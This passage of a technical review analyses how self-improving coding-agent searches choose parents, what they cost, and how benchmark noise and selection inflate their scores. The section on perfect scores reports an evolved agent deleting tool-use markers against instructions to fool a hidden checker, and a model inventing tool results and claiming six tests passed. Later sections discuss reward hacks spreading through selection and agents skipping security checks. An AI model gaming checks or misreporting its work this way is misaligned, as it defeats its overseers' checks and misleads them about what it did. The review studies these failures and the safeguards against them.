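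Zhang and colleagues attribute the Darwin Gödel Machine's advantage over the version with a fixed meta agent to self-improvement. If better agents made better modifications, a child's gain should tend to increase with its parent's ability. There was no sign of this in the full SWE-bench run.

The same logs can also be used to test how much analyzing failed tasks helped. The system usually picks a failed task at random and shows it to o1. If the resulting modification addresses the cause of that failure, the child should solve that task more often than the other tasks its parent failed. Across 145 modifications from all six runs, the children solved the chosen task 8.3% of the time and the other tasks their parents had failed 11.6% of the time.

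The analysis could still be useful, because the prompt asks o1 for a general improvement, and a change that helped equally with every failure would have no extra effect on the one o1 was shown. Early in the SWE-bench run, for instance, o1 responded to three different failures with the same proposal, to let the agent edit a range of lines. But the logs contain no evidence that seeing a particular failure helped the system fix it.

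### Comparison with agents that people built

In April 2025, OpenHands with CodeAct v2.1 was the best open-source agent whose SWE-bench results the benchmark's team had reproduced. It also used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and it solved 53.0% of the full benchmark and 51.0% of the 200 tasks that the Darwin Gödel Machine used. The evolved agent solved 50.0% of those 200 tasks, two fewer than OpenHands, so the two agents were about equal. However, the search had used these tasks to choose its best agent, which probably makes its score somewhat too high. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the best closed-source agents scored higher than theirs.

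On the Polyglot benchmark, the starting agent scored below Aider, a tool made by the benchmark's developer, and the best evolved agent scored far above it. The Darwin Gödel Machine paper presents this as a strong comparison because Aider's developers had tested the tool against Polyglot "for over a year". But the Polyglot leaderboard launched in December 2024, about five months before the paper appeared, so Aider had less time to adapt to the benchmark than the paper suggests.

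The comparison with OpenHands is more impressive. The search started from an agent with two basic tools and matched a leading hand-built agent that used the same model, although people had written the starting agent and the advice in o1's prompt.

### Time and cost

The SWE-bench run took about two weeks. Zhang and colleagues put the cost of the full system at $22,000, and the cost of a run with the fixed meta agent or without an archive at about $10,000 each. The ablations therefore compare versions that made the same number of agents at different costs. The full system cost more partly because it produced more working agents, and only those go on to the longer tests.

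For the price of one full run, the researchers could have run the fixed meta agent twice, or once for roughly twice as long. They argue that a method that keeps improving is worth the higher price, and the fixed version's early levelling-off supports this. But they ran the fixed version only once on SWE-bench, so the levelling-off may not have been typical. They also leave open whether the full system would have kept improving beyond 80 iterations.

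The researchers think a fair cost comparison with commercial agents should include the salaries of the engineers who build those agents. They also expect the Darwin Gödel Machine to become cheaper as models improve and computing costs fall.

Testing an agent on 60 Polyglot tasks with o3-mini costs about $5, compared with $350 on SWE-bench. Testing 80 agents this way on Polyglot would cost about $400, plus the cost of making the modifications. Several more runs of each ablation on Polyglot would have cost much less than one more on SWE-bench, and would have given a much better idea of how much self-modification contributed.

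## Which agent should be modified next?

Making and testing one new agent can cost hundreds of dollars, so a search budget often covers only a few dozen, and the results depend heavily on which agents the search builds on. The Darwin Gödel Machine picks parents at random, favoring those with high scores and few children. Some other systems always edit the best agent or the newest one, while others judge an agent by its descendants or pool the experience of several agents.

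### Always editing the best agent

*A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025) uses the simplest of these rules, which is to modify the best agent so far. It appeared a month before the Darwin Gödel Machine. In each round, the system tests the newest agent and keeps it in an archive with its results. The best agent in the archive then looks through the others for ideas and past mistakes before editing its own code to create the next version. AIDE², a 2026 system, also edits the best agent so far.

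"Best" takes in speed and cost as well as the benchmark score:

U = 0.5 × score + 0.25 × (1 − cost/$10) + 0.25 × (1 − time/300 s)

Cost and time are measured per problem and capped at $10 and 300 seconds, and running out of time halves U. Under this formula, finishing 30 seconds sooner raises U as much as scoring 5 percentage points higher.

A run of 15 rounds, mostly with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, cost about $7,000. On 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the score rose from 17% to 53% in round 14, then fell to 51% in round 15. The starting agent could only overwrite whole files, and the search soon added better editing tools. Part of the gain came from speed, because the five-minute limit had cut off many early attempts. In a second run, on mathematics and science questions, the agents improved little. They mostly passed the question to OpenAI's o3-mini, which already did well without a scaffold.

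The rule protects well against bad changes. In round 13, the SWE-bench score fell from 44% to 27%, and the new agent was slower and more expensive. The system therefore went back to an earlier agent for round 14, which produced the best score of the run.

But the search can get stuck on an agent that scored well by luck. Suppose an agent that can solve 45% of such tasks happens to solve 28 out of 50 (56%). A child that can solve 50% is better, but it must solve at least 29 to replace its parent, which happens about one time in six. Until some child does, the search keeps editing the lucky agent. The search can also get stuck when an improvement needs two changes and the first one lowers the score, because it never builds on the first.

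Robeyns and colleagues report that a search can also get stuck on its early ideas. A run that began with a poor idea, such as caching open files, tended to produce variations on it, even though the archive held the failed attempts as examples of what to avoid.

### Judging an agent by its descendants

Choosing the best agent to modify assumes that high-scoring agents have high-scoring descendants. Wang and colleagues tested this assumption while developing the Huxley-Gödel Machine. They ran three systems, found the best score among each agent's descendants, and measured how well it correlated with the quantity each system uses to choose parents.

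| System | Quantity used to choose parents | SWE-bench (60 tasks) | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Improving Coding Agent | The agent's own score | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's own score | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | Pooled results of its descendants | 0.78 | 0.63 |

These correlations give more weight to agents with more test results. Without the weighting, the Huxley-Gödel Machine's lead on SWE-bench is much smaller (0.51, against 0.44 and 0.41), but its lead on Polyglot is larger. Wang and colleagues left out the agent's own results and the whole branch containing its best descendant, so that no result was used to predict itself.

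*Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) treats this mismatch as illustrating that solving tasks and improving agents are different abilities. That may be right, but part of the mismatch comes from how family trees work. Every other agent descends from the starting agent, so the starting agent has the best of them as a descendant, even though it usually scores low itself. Older agents have also had more time to produce a good descendant. Scores from a few dozen tasks are noisy, which weakens any correlation. The comparison also favours the Huxley-Gödel Machine because it uses results from existing descendants, whereas an agent's own score is available before it has any descendants.

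In biology, a clade is an ancestor and all its descendants. Wang and colleagues define an agent's clade-metaproductivity as the expected score of the best agent in its clade at the end of the search. They prove that a system with access to this exact value could make the same decisions as a Gödel machine. The proof assumes that only the final agent matters, that tests are repeatable, that proofs use no resources and that every modification uses the same amount. *Gödel Machines* treated the resources used by proofs as part of the problem.

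In practice, the system has to estimate the value. It adds up all the tasks that members of the clade have solved, S, and all those they have failed, F, and calculates

clade score = S / (S + F).

This estimate averages over the descendants that exist, whereas the true value concerns the best one that will exist. The true value also depends on the limited budget. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) proves that, in the long run, a program's best possible lineage is at least as good as any of its descendants' best lineages, because the program can lead to everything they can. With unlimited time, there would be no reason to prefer any descendant to the starting agent as a parent.

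### Thompson sampling

The Huxley-Gödel Machine does not simply pick the highest clade score, because a clade with few results may have been lucky or unlucky. It uses Thompson sampling, a standard method for choosing between uncertain options. For each agent, the system draws a random number from the distribution

Beta(τ(1 + S), τ(1 + F))

and modifies the agent with the highest draw. The draws fall between 0 and 1. They cluster around the clade score if the clade has many results, and spread widely if it has few. An agent with no results at all can draw any number with equal probability early in the search, so new agents get a chance. The factor τ is the total budget divided by the remaining budget. It starts at 1 and grows, which makes the choice less random towards the end.

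Suppose a search has produced seven agents and tested each on 20 tasks. B and C are children of the starting agent, A. D and E are children of B, while F and G are children of C.

| Agent | Tasks solved | Clade total | Clade score | One possible draw (τ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 of 20 | 58 of 140 | 41% | 0.43 |
| B | 13 of 20 | 22 of 60 | 37% | 0.39 |
| C | 11 of 20 | 30 of 60 | 50% | 0.56 |
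| D | 5 of 20 | 5 of 20 | 25% | 0.29 |
| E | 4 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 20% | 0.22 |
| F | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 50% | 0.52 |
| G | 9 of 20 | 9 of 20 | 45% | 0.41 |

B's own score, 65%, is the highest, so a rule that always edits the best agent would pick it. But both of B's children did badly, which suggests that B was lucky or is hard to improve. C scored lower, at 55%, but its children did better than B's. With the draws in the table, the Huxley-Gödel Machine picks C. C's draw would beat B's about 93% of the time, although F or G would often beat both because their draws vary more.

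The Darwin Gödel Machine's formula would pick B 18% of the time, C 14%, and F or G 58%. It too would usually build on C's side of the tree, because it favours agents without children. The two rules therefore differ less in this example than their treatment of B and C suggests.

The clade score is also limited in how much it favors weak ancestors with strong descendants. It is a weighted average of an agent's own score and its children's clade scores, so if an agent's descendants do better than the agent, at least one child must have a higher clade score than its parent. The rule will then tend to pick that child over the parent. The clade score mainly steers the search away from agents like B, whose own scores are high but whose descendants do badly.

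### What the Huxley-Gödel Machine achieved

The Huxley-Gödel Machine also tests agents differently. The Darwin Gödel Machine tests each new agent on a batch of at least 10 tasks, even if it fails the first nine. The Huxley-Gödel Machine assigns one task at a time, using Thompson sampling on each agent's own results to choose which agent attempts it. It creates a new agent only when the number of agents is no more than N^0.6, where N is the number of task attempts so far. This allows about 16 agents after 100 attempts and about 55 after 800, or one agent for every 14 or 15 attempts by that point.

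Wang and colleagues gave each of the three systems 800 task attempts and the same starting agent. On SWE-bench, GPT-5 wrote the modifications and GPT-5 mini solved the tasks. On Polyglot, two open-weight Qwen models did this work.

| System | SWE-bench (60 tasks) | CPU-hours | Polyglot | CPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 40.0% | – | 20.3% | – |
| Self-Improving Coding Agent | 50.0% | Did not finish | 25.4% | 572 |
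| Darwin Gödel Machine | 53.3% | 1,231 | 27.1% | 2,385 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 56.7% | 517 | 30.5% | 347 |

The Huxley-Gödel Machine scored highest on both SWE-bench and Polyglot, but it beat the Darwin Gödel Machine by only two tasks out of 60 on SWE-bench. Its lead on Polyglot would also be two tasks if that set had 59 tasks, which fits the scores. With one score per system on each benchmark, such small leads could easily be luck.

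The savings in computing time are much larger, by a factor of 2.4 on SWE-bench and 6.9 on Polyglot, but they probably come more from scheduling than from the choice of parent. The Huxley-Gödel Machine starts a new job whenever a processor becomes free, instead of waiting for the slowest test in a batch. CPU-hours also exclude the cost of model calls, and all three systems were allowed the same number of task attempts. Wang and colleagues put the total cost of their experiments at about $5,000.

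The Self-Improving Coding Agent's SWE-bench run failed after 360 attempts because its requests kept exceeding the model's length limit. Always editing the best agent may have made this worse. If the best agent can no longer produce a working child, nothing can replace it, and the search picks it again.

In a larger run of 8,000 attempts on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, the Huxley-Gödel Machine raised GPT-5 mini's score from 53.2% to 61.4%. That run did not include a rival search, so it provides little evidence about the choice of parent. Other researchers have nevertheless adopted the clade score. The University of Cambridge's *who evaluates the evaluator* (2026) describes a later system that uses it with Thompson sampling to decide which agent to test.

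### Sharing experience between lineages

In all these systems, each agent has a single parent. If one branch of the tree develops a good search tool and another a good editing tool, no agent inherits both. *Group-Evolving Agents* (Weng, Antoniades et al., 2026) addresses this by choosing two parents at a time and letting each learn from the other. Both parents receive the same records, which contain each parent's past code changes and its log and result on a task it failed. Each parent then writes its own child.

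To choose the pair, the system ranks every agent by

success rate × √novelty

and takes the top two. Novelty measures how much the set of tasks an agent solves differs from the sets solved by the four agents most like it. Weng and colleagues call this a mild bias towards novelty, but it can matter a good deal. Being four times as novel raises an agent's rank as much as doubling its success rate.

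Group-Evolving Agents reached 71.0% on SWE-bench Verified, against 56.7% for a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that produced the same number of agents, and 88.3% on Polyglot, against 68.3%. Each system produced 60 agents on SWE-bench and 40 on Polyglot. A full run of either cost about $13,000 on SWE-bench and $1,500 on Polyglot.

The SWE-bench scores probably come from different sets of tasks, because 56.7% is 34 out of 60 and can't occur on the full 500 tasks, while 71.0% is 355 out of 500 and can't occur on 60. The Polyglot comparison is more convincing, since both scores fit a 60-task test and differ by 12 tasks. Both systems switched from Claude Haiku 4.5 to the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5 partway through, so the rise from the starting scores (20.0% and 38.2%) is not all due to better scaffolds.

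Weng and colleagues also traced nine useful tools through the SWE-bench runs. Their best agent had eight of them and the baseline's best had five. The four that the baseline's best agent lacked had also appeared in the baseline run, but in branches that did not lead to that agent, which is direct evidence that good ideas in a tree can fail to reach its best agent. They report that their best agent drew on 17 earlier agents, compared with 9 for the baseline's best, but this difference follows almost automatically from giving each child the records of two parents.

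In a separate test, the researchers planted bugs in agents' code. Group-Evolving Agents repaired them in 1.4 rounds on average, compared with 5 for the baseline. But in all five trials, the faulty agent could see a working agent's records, which made the repair much easier.

In *Mendel Gödel Machine*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) similarly object that earlier systems use the archive only to rank agents. They keep the Huxley-Gödel Machine's rule for choosing parents but change what the parent sees before it edits itself. The parent may see its own attempts at two different tasks, which can reveal a recurring weakness, or another lineage's attempt at a task it failed. With an open-weight Qwen model, this search raised the Polyglot score from 50.8% to 93.3%. They also prove that such comparisons speed up the search, but the proof assumes that the comparisons reliably narrow down the cause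 of a failure.

### Forecasting a change before testing it

A good parent can still write a bad modification, which usually becomes clear only after testing. Xie, Xu and Jiang (2026), in *Predict Before You Modify*, added a forecasting step to *Hyperagents*, the successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine, and left its rule for choosing parents unchanged. That rule lowers a good parent's weight more slowly than the Darwin Gödel Machine's rule does. An agent's first child lowers its weight by only 0.2%, instead of halving it, and four children lower it by 12%.

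Once the parent has drafted a change, a language model reads the draft and the results of past changes, and estimates the child's chance of solving each task. If the predicted score is below the parent's, the parent sees the forecast and may revise the draft once. The system tests the child regardless of the forecast, so the forecasts improve drafts but don't reduce the number of tests. Every five rounds, the system proposes a new version of the forecasting program and adopts it only if it predicts the next five results better than the current version does.

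In one case, a draft left some text outside its quotation marks, which broke the program. The forecaster gave an 88% probability that the agent would fail to finish each task. The parent then repaired the error, and the child solved 11 tasks.

Xie and colleagues ran each version five times for 40 rounds on Polyglot. Their main measure is the best score found so far, averaged over the rounds, so finding good agents early raises it. Its median was 0.306 with forecasts and 0.210 for *Hyperagents*. On 166 held-out tasks, the final agents with forecasts gained a median of 13.3 percentage points over the starting agent, compared with 5.4 for *Hyperagents*.

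However, the runs with forecasts and revisions used more than three times as many tokens. When the researchers compared the two systems at the same number of tokens, the advantage on the main measure shrank from 46% to 10.9%. They also tested whether just asking the parent to reconsider its draft would work as well.

| Version | Average score of children on 10 screening tasks | Children that qualified for the full test | Tokens per run (millions) |
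|---|---|---|---|
| No revision (*Hyperagents*) | 17.0% | 5% | 49 |
| Revise every draft, no forecast | 29.3% | 35% | 139 |
| Revise every draft, with forecast | 36.5% | 57.5% | 208 |
| Revise only after a poor forecast | 29.5% | 45% | 170 |

Much of the improvement in the children came from revising the draft. Xie and colleagues estimate that revising only after poor forecasts adds 0.044 to the main measure compared with revising every draft without a forecast, but the 95% interval runs from −0.065 to 0.093. At equal token use, the difference falls to 0.012. The forecasts may help, but five runs are too few to show it. Revising without forecasts is much simpler, and any of the other systems could adopt it.

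### Searching without benchmark scores

*SelfSearch* (Yang, Kong and Jo, 2026) uses no benchmark scores during the search, so it has nothing to rank parents by. It runs two lineages for ten generations and always edits the latest agent in each. One lineage is told to add capabilities the agent lacks, and the other to improve how the agent changes course when a plan fails. Before editing itself, each agent reads records of the previous editing session in both lineages, including failed commands.

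The idea is that editing an agent takes the same skills as other programming work. If an agent has trouble reading a long file while editing itself, it can build a tool for that, and the tool may also help with other tasks. Within two generations, one lineage had added tools for replacing exact text and viewing selected lines, which the Darwin Gödel Machine's winning lineage also had. Agents can evidently find such tools without benchmark scores, at least with 2026 models, which may know them from existing coding agents.

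On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks that an agent performs on a command line, the lineage for new capabilities raised the success rate from 43.8% to 55.1% with GPT-5.6 models and from 65.2% to 73.0% with DeepSeek V4 models. Removing the records of earlier editing sessions lowered the average score on SWE-bench Verified by 2 to 3 points. Researchers still guided the search, having refined its instructions by studying the edits made in pilot runs.

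Yang and colleagues compared SelfSearch with two searches that did use scores. Linear search always edits the latest agent. Archive search alternates between editing the highest-scoring agent and editing one picked at random from all earlier agents. Both searches made ten revisions, tested each on ten SWE-bench tasks and submitted the revision with the highest score. The final comparison used 110 other tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 60 from SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers other programming languages.

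| Method | GPT-5.6: Verified (out of 110) | GPT-5.6: Multilingual (out of 60) | GPT-5.6: search cost | DeepSeek V4: Verified (out of 110) | DeepSeek V4: Multilingual (out of 60) | DeepSeek V4: search cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 84 | 32 | – | 90 | 41 | – |
| Linear search | 85 | 36 | $12.35 | 90 | 44 | $8.59 |
| Archive search | 84 | 34 | $7.53 | 95 | 42 | $7.90 |
| SelfSearch, capability lineage | 86 | 36 | $6.52 for both | 96 | 40 | $4.03 for both |
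| SelfSearch, adaptive lineage | 83 | 35 | – | 96 | 44 | – |

SelfSearch did about as well as the searches that used scores, and cost less. But it produces two agents without identifying the better one, and its search cost excludes the tests needed to find out. With DeepSeek, for instance, the agent from the capability lineage solved one task fewer than the starting agent on SWE-bench Multilingual, while the agent from the adaptive lineage solved three more. Yang and colleagues also acknowledge that the methods had unequal budgets.

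### Is an archive needed?

An archive can supply parents, give the next editor something to learn from, and keep good agents so that the search can submit one at the end. The Darwin Gödel Machine's ablations did not settle whether a search needs old agents as parents. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the Darwin Gödel Machine scored only one or two tasks higher than the Self-Improving Coding Agent, which always edits its best agent. The Self-Improving Coding Agent completed less than half of its SWE-bench run.

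In the most direct comparison, by Yang and colleagues, linear search beat archive search in three of the four settings. It won those by only one or two tasks each, while archive search won the fourth by five. With only ten revisions, a bad change also had little time to do lasting damage. Stronger models probably make fewer bad changes, which would reduce the value of going back to older agents.

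The case for keeping records of earlier work is somewhat stronger. Group-Evolving Agents had a clear lead on Polyglot, and SelfSearch did slightly worse without its records. A system could get either benefit by learning from old agents without modifying them. Keeping old agents also gives the system more candidates to submit at the end. Linear search never went back to modify an earlier agent, but it could still submit one if later revisions scored worse.

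Storing old agents costs almost nothing, but researchers must decide how much of the budget to spend on modifying and testing them. Repeated runs that change only the rule for choosing parents would help them decide. At the DeepSeek prices above, ten linear and ten archive searches would cost about $165, and testing the 20 winners on the same 170 tasks would cost roughly another $110.

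## How can selecting on a benchmark score go wrong?

Nearly all these searches use benchmark scores to choose parents or the final agent to submit. An agent may score high because it is good, because it was lucky, or because its code exploits a weakness in the measurement. The more agents a search tests, the more chances it has to find one that scores high through luck or an exploit.

### Selection by luck

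Suppose a search produces 80 agents that are all equally good. Each has a 50% chance of solving any task, and each attempts 60 tasks. If the results are independent, like coin flips, an agent's score has a standard error of

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 60) ≈ 6.5 percentage points.

The highest of 80 such scores will be, on average, about 2.4 standard errors above the mean, so the top-scoring agent will score near 66%. The search seems to have found a 16-point improvement, although all the agents are equally good. On new tasks, the top-scoring agent would score about 50%.

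Statisticians call this the winner's curse. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) cites an audit of 41 papers on self-improving agents. Most of the papers made two or more evaluation mistakes.

Real agents differ in ability, so luck usually explains only part of a winner's lead. If the agents' true success rates also had a standard deviation of 6.5 points, the best measured score would be about 72%, and the winner's true rate would be about 61%. The search would have found a better agent, but the measured improvement would be about twice the true one.

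The coin-flip calculation overstates the noise when all agents attempt the same tasks. Some tasks are easy for every agent and others almost impossible, so results on them vary little from run to run. Suppose each agent solves half of the tasks 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. The average score is still 50%, but the standard error falls to 3.9 points, and the best of 80 equally good agents would score about 59%. Repeating the runs reduces this noise further, but a test on different tasks is needed to show whether an agent merely suits those 60.

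In the Darwin Gödel Machine's Polyglot run, the best agent scored 24 points higher than the starting agent on the 50 tasks that guided the search, but only 16.5 points higher on the full benchmark of 225 tasks. The starting agent, which had not been selected for its score, got about 14% on both sets. The full benchmark includes the original 50 tasks, so the gain measured on it is still slightly inflated. If each agent solved as many of those 50 as it had during the search, the score on the other 175 rose from about 14% to 29%. Most of the improvement was therefore real, but the score on the 50 tasks overstated it.

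Luck can also accumulate from round to round. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) reports eight runs each of two evolutionary systems, SkillOpt-Lite and GEPA, on Terminal-Bench. The systems scored each candidate on one attempt per task, and by those scores the gains grew to between 6.9 and 9.0 points. When the researchers retested every version on the same tasks, with eight attempts at each, the gains were between −3.2 and +0.4 points. Since the tasks hadn't changed, nearly all the apparent progress was luck.

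### Evolved scaffolds and majority voting

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared automated searches with a method without search. The scaffolds used the small model GPT-4.1 nano to answer questions from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. Each candidate scaffold answered the 30 questions from 2024 three times, with up to ten model calls per question. The researchers then tested the winners on the 2025 questions, which appeared after the model's training data ended.

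The three search methods tested were ADAS, ShinkaEvolve (an evolutionary system), and random sampling, which asks a model for 50 separate scaffolds and keeps the best. The alternative was majority voting, which asks the model the same question five or ten times and submits the most common answer.

Every search method's scaffold scored more than 10 points lower on the 2025 questions than on the 2024 questions, while majority voting scored about 5 points lower. The 2025 questions were probably harder, roughly by the amount that majority voting fell. Luck could account for the rest of the scaffolds' drop. Gideoni and colleagues estimate that reducing the standard deviation of a score to 0.5 points would take more than 60 attempts at each question. This implies that with three attempts the standard deviation is about 2.2 points, and the best of 50 equally good scaffolds would score about 5 points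 too high.

All the scaffolds from the original searches did worse than majority voting on the 2025 questions. When retested ten times on the 2024 questions, they were less accurate than they had been during the searches. ShinkaEvolve and random sampling also no longer clearly differed in the retest, where a run of ShinkaEvolve's scaffold would beat a run of the randomly sampled one 49% of the time.

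Majority voting suits this competition unusually well because every answer is a whole number, so correct answers match exactly. Correct fixes for the same software bug, by contrast, rarely match. The experiment is therefore better evidence that small tests mislead a search than that voting would beat evolved scaffolds on other tasks.

### Retesting the best candidates

Gideoni and colleagues recommend an evaluation cascade, which gives every candidate a short test and only the most promising a longer one. They estimate that retesting the top 20% requires about half as much testing as giving every candidate the longer test. For final results, they recommend at least 300 answers, which for the AIME means ten attempts at each of the 30 questions.

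The Darwin Gödel Machine also tests agents in a cascade, but the score on its longer test includes the results of the shorter one. Suppose an agent with a true success rate of 45% happens to solve 33 of its first 60 tasks (55%). After 140 more tasks, its overall score will be 48% on average, because the lucky early results still count. Scoring the agent only on the new tasks would remove this bias.

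The second recommendation concerns how to compare candidates. An average can hide large differences between runs. In an example from the paper, one scaffold always scores 20%, while another scores 12% in nine runs out of ten and 100% in the tenth. The erratic scaffold has the higher average, 20.8%, but loses to the steady one 90% of the time. Gideoni and colleagues therefore propose the probability of dominance:

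P(A₁ > A₂, A₃, …, A_M)

The search can estimate the probability that one run of scaffold A₁ beats one run of each of the others by repeatedly drawing one recorded score for each scaffold and counting how often A₁ has the highest score. This probability is a sensible measure for someone who wants a reliable result from a single run. A user who runs the scaffold many times and cares about the total number of correct answers should still prefer the scaffold with the higher average.

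With both improvements to the testing, random sampling made up its earlier shortfall. It found a scaffold that did about as well on the 2025 questions as majority voting with ten answers, but not clearly better.

Testing each candidate on more tasks leaves fewer evaluations for new candidates. In *RoboPhD* (2026), GEPA had a budget of 1,500 evaluations, which let it explore about 7 candidates with 200 validation tasks or about 13 with 100. The smaller validation set led to better final test scores in all eight comparisons, even though its validation scores were noisier.

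Setting tasks aside for selection may also improve the estimate of an agent's performance more than it improves the agent. *Recursive Self-Evolving Agents via Held-Out Selection* (2026) describes a search on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks. When the search selected candidates on the same tasks it used to develop them, the winner scored 100% on those tasks but 66.7% on the final test. When it selected on separate tasks, the winner scored 67.3% on the final test. The two agents were about equally good, but the first agent's selection score was 33 points higher than its final test score.

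### A perfect score without a fix

Retesting will expose an agent that scored well by luck, but not one that exploits the measurement, because it will do so again. Zhang and colleagues found such a case when they used the Darwin Gödel Machine to correct a fault in its agents. The fault was that in very long conversations, Claude sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as ordinary text without running the tool. In one log, it reported that six tests had passed when it had run none. Sakana AI adds that the invented log became part of the agent's context, so the agent later treated its changes as having passed.

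To detect this, the researchers had the agent's code put markers in the log whenever a tool ran. If the model imitated the log, it would copy the markers into its own text, where a checking program could find them. Each agent attempted three SWE-bench tasks and received a score from 0 to 2. It earned the first point for not making up tool use, and could then earn the second for using tools in every model call.

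Over 150 iterations of the search, one agent partly corrected the fault and scored 1.67. Another reached the maximum of 2.0 after only two modifications, without correcting the fault. It removed the markers, despite an instruction to leave them alone, so the checking program found nothing.

The researchers had hidden the checking program from the agents, and report that this kind of cheating was more common when it was visible. Hiding it was not enough here because the agents could rewrite the code that contained the markers. A record of tool calls kept outside the agent's code would have closed this loophole.

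Sakana AI also counts the invented test results as reward hacking. They are a different problem because they misled the agent about its own work but could not make SWE-bench's hidden tests pass.

Protecting the scoring code does not prevent every hack. In *Harmony Harness* (2026), the search could rewrite the whole scaffold but none of the files that scored it. It still produced a false perfect score on 30 security tasks where the original scaffold had scored 46.7%. For instance, a scaffold can contain information that helps only with the search tasks. The paper therefore gives no weight to its system's 93.3% security score on those tasks and relies on two held-out sets. On these, the system produced working and secure code for 86.7% and 66.7% of tasks.

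Evolution can also spread a hack. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) warns that one inflated score can dominate the choice of parents, so that later candidates inherit the hack. Under the Darwin Gödel Machine's formula, an agent that scored 90% by cheating would be 3.7 times as likely to become a parent as an honest agent that scored 40% and had the same number of children. The 2026 paper's system, Vesper, has a second agent read each candidate's code and exclude suspected hacks from the pool of parents.

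Longer searches give reward hacks more opportunity to appear. *SpecBench* (2026) reproduces, in an appendix, an earlier study of agents that repeatedly optimised code against a proxy test. The share of optimisations that improved the proxy score without improving performance on the real task rose from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100. The study counts all of these as reward hacking, although some may be ordinary overfitting. But *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) reports that the rate of reward hacking on a separate set of tasks fell from 55% to 32% along the lineage of AIDE².

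People who use such systems find these hacks hard to foresee. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of AlphaEvolve's users, one person said the system had created a new type of list and redefined its length. An AI critic checked each experiment for known loopholes before it began, but reward hacks were still common.

### What the benchmark leaves out

Zhang and colleagues also worry that selection could amplify faults that the benchmark does not measure. A coding benchmark checks whether tests pass, but may not check whether the code is secure. Suppose a modification makes an agent skip a slow security check, so that it finishes more tasks within the time limit. Its score rises, it becomes a more likely parent, and its descendants also skip the check without losing points for it. The researchers add that repeated self-modification could make an agent's code too complicated for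 people to understand, which would make such faults harder to notice.

Besides using the sandbox and time limits, the researchers restricted the search to coding benchmarks and monitored the changes. The archive records each change and the agent it came from, which let them discover the missing markers. They did not use the evolved agents in real software projects, and they found no harmful or malicious behaviour. These were reasonable precautions for a small experiment. But a sandbox limits what a bad agent can do without making the search less likely to select one, and a record of changes helps only if somebody reads it. Sakana AI acknowledges that preventing agents from trying to cheat needs more work.

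The researchers suggest adding safety to the evaluation criteria, or giving the system a part that it cannot modify and that can halt the rest. But an agent could game the added safety criteria, as one did in their own experiment when they tried to measure fabricated tool use, which the benchmark had left out.

Tests of the agent's own code can quickly catch some unintended changes. *Small but Mighty* (Cheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) collected 470 rewrites of parts of an open-source coding agent, of which 217 changed its behaviour. The project's existing tests rejected 25.3% of these. Test suites that the researchers had evolved for this purpose rejected 59.9%, and wrongly rejected 4.0% of the harmless rewrites. Each decision took 3.5 seconds and needed no model calls. The evolved tests still missed 87 of the 217, and they cannot distinguish a harmful change from a deliberate improvement.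 They therefore suit rewrites that should leave the agent's behaviour unchanged, such as those that make its code faster.

### Statistical evidence before accepting a change

*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin et al., 2025) replaces the original Gödel machine's proof with a statistical test. The search can use any data to develop a candidate. The system then freezes the candidate, compares it with the current version on newly drawn tasks, and adopts it only if the evidence is strong enough.

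For each new task, let X be 1 if only the candidate solves it, −1 if only the current version does, and 0 otherwise. In one form of the test, the evidence after n tasks is

E = (1 + λX₁)(1 + λX₂) … (1 + λXₙ),

where λ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. If the candidate is no better, E does not grow on average, and the probability that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α. The system can therefore check E as the results come in and accept the candidate once E reaches 1/α. With λ = 0.5 and α = 0.025, E must reach 40, which takes ten wins if there are no losses.

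One test at α = 0.025 gives little protection over a long search, because each new candidate is another chance for an error. Wu and colleagues therefore divide a total error budget δ among the tests. One way is to give test k the level

α_k = δ / [k(k + 1)].

With δ = 5%, the first test has a level of 2.5%, the second 0.83% and the tenth 0.045%. The levels add up to no more than 5%, so the probability of ever accepting a change that brings no improvement is at most 5%. The guarantee holds even though earlier results influence later candidates.

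In a simulated search over settings for a numerical program, a quick eight-task comparison accepted at least one useless or harmful change in 76.5% of 2,000 runs. The statistical rule, which uses an error budget shared across tests, accepted no such changes and raised the final success rate from 75.8% to 77.7%, but used 8.9 times as many task comparisons. Testing each change separately at the 5% level did equally well with slightly fewer comparisons. In other simulations, where improvements were small, the shared budget led the system to reject many good changes, and it accepted about 0.3 improvements per run, compared with 1.3 under separate tests.

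The cost would be much higher for coding agents. In He's reanalysis of the Darwin Gödel Machine, a typical modification changed the result on about 22% of tasks. At that rate, by a standard approximation, a test at the 2.5% significance level would need about 700 tasks to have an 80% chance of confirming a true improvement of 5 points, but SWE-bench Verified has only 500. At nearly $6 per task for each agent, this one decision would cost about $8,000, over a third of the price of the whole original run. Wu and colleagues could make 25,000 comparisons per decision in a demonstration with an image classifier because those took only half a minute.

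Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, use a less strict rule called TRUST, which tolerates some errors but limits the expected share of accepted changes that do serious harm. They compared it with other rules on two question-answering benchmarks and one programming benchmark, using two models. The table gives averages over the six combinations of benchmark and model, each with five runs of 30 rounds.

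| Rule for accepting a change | Accepted changes that brought no improvement | Final gain on held-out tasks (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Any higher score | 45.6% | 23.6 |
| Separate test for each change (PACE) | 1.1% | 22.4 |
| Wu and colleagues' rule, first version | None accepted | 0.0 |
| Wu and colleagues' rule, second version | 0% | 2.8 |
| TRUST | 2.8% | 24.8 |

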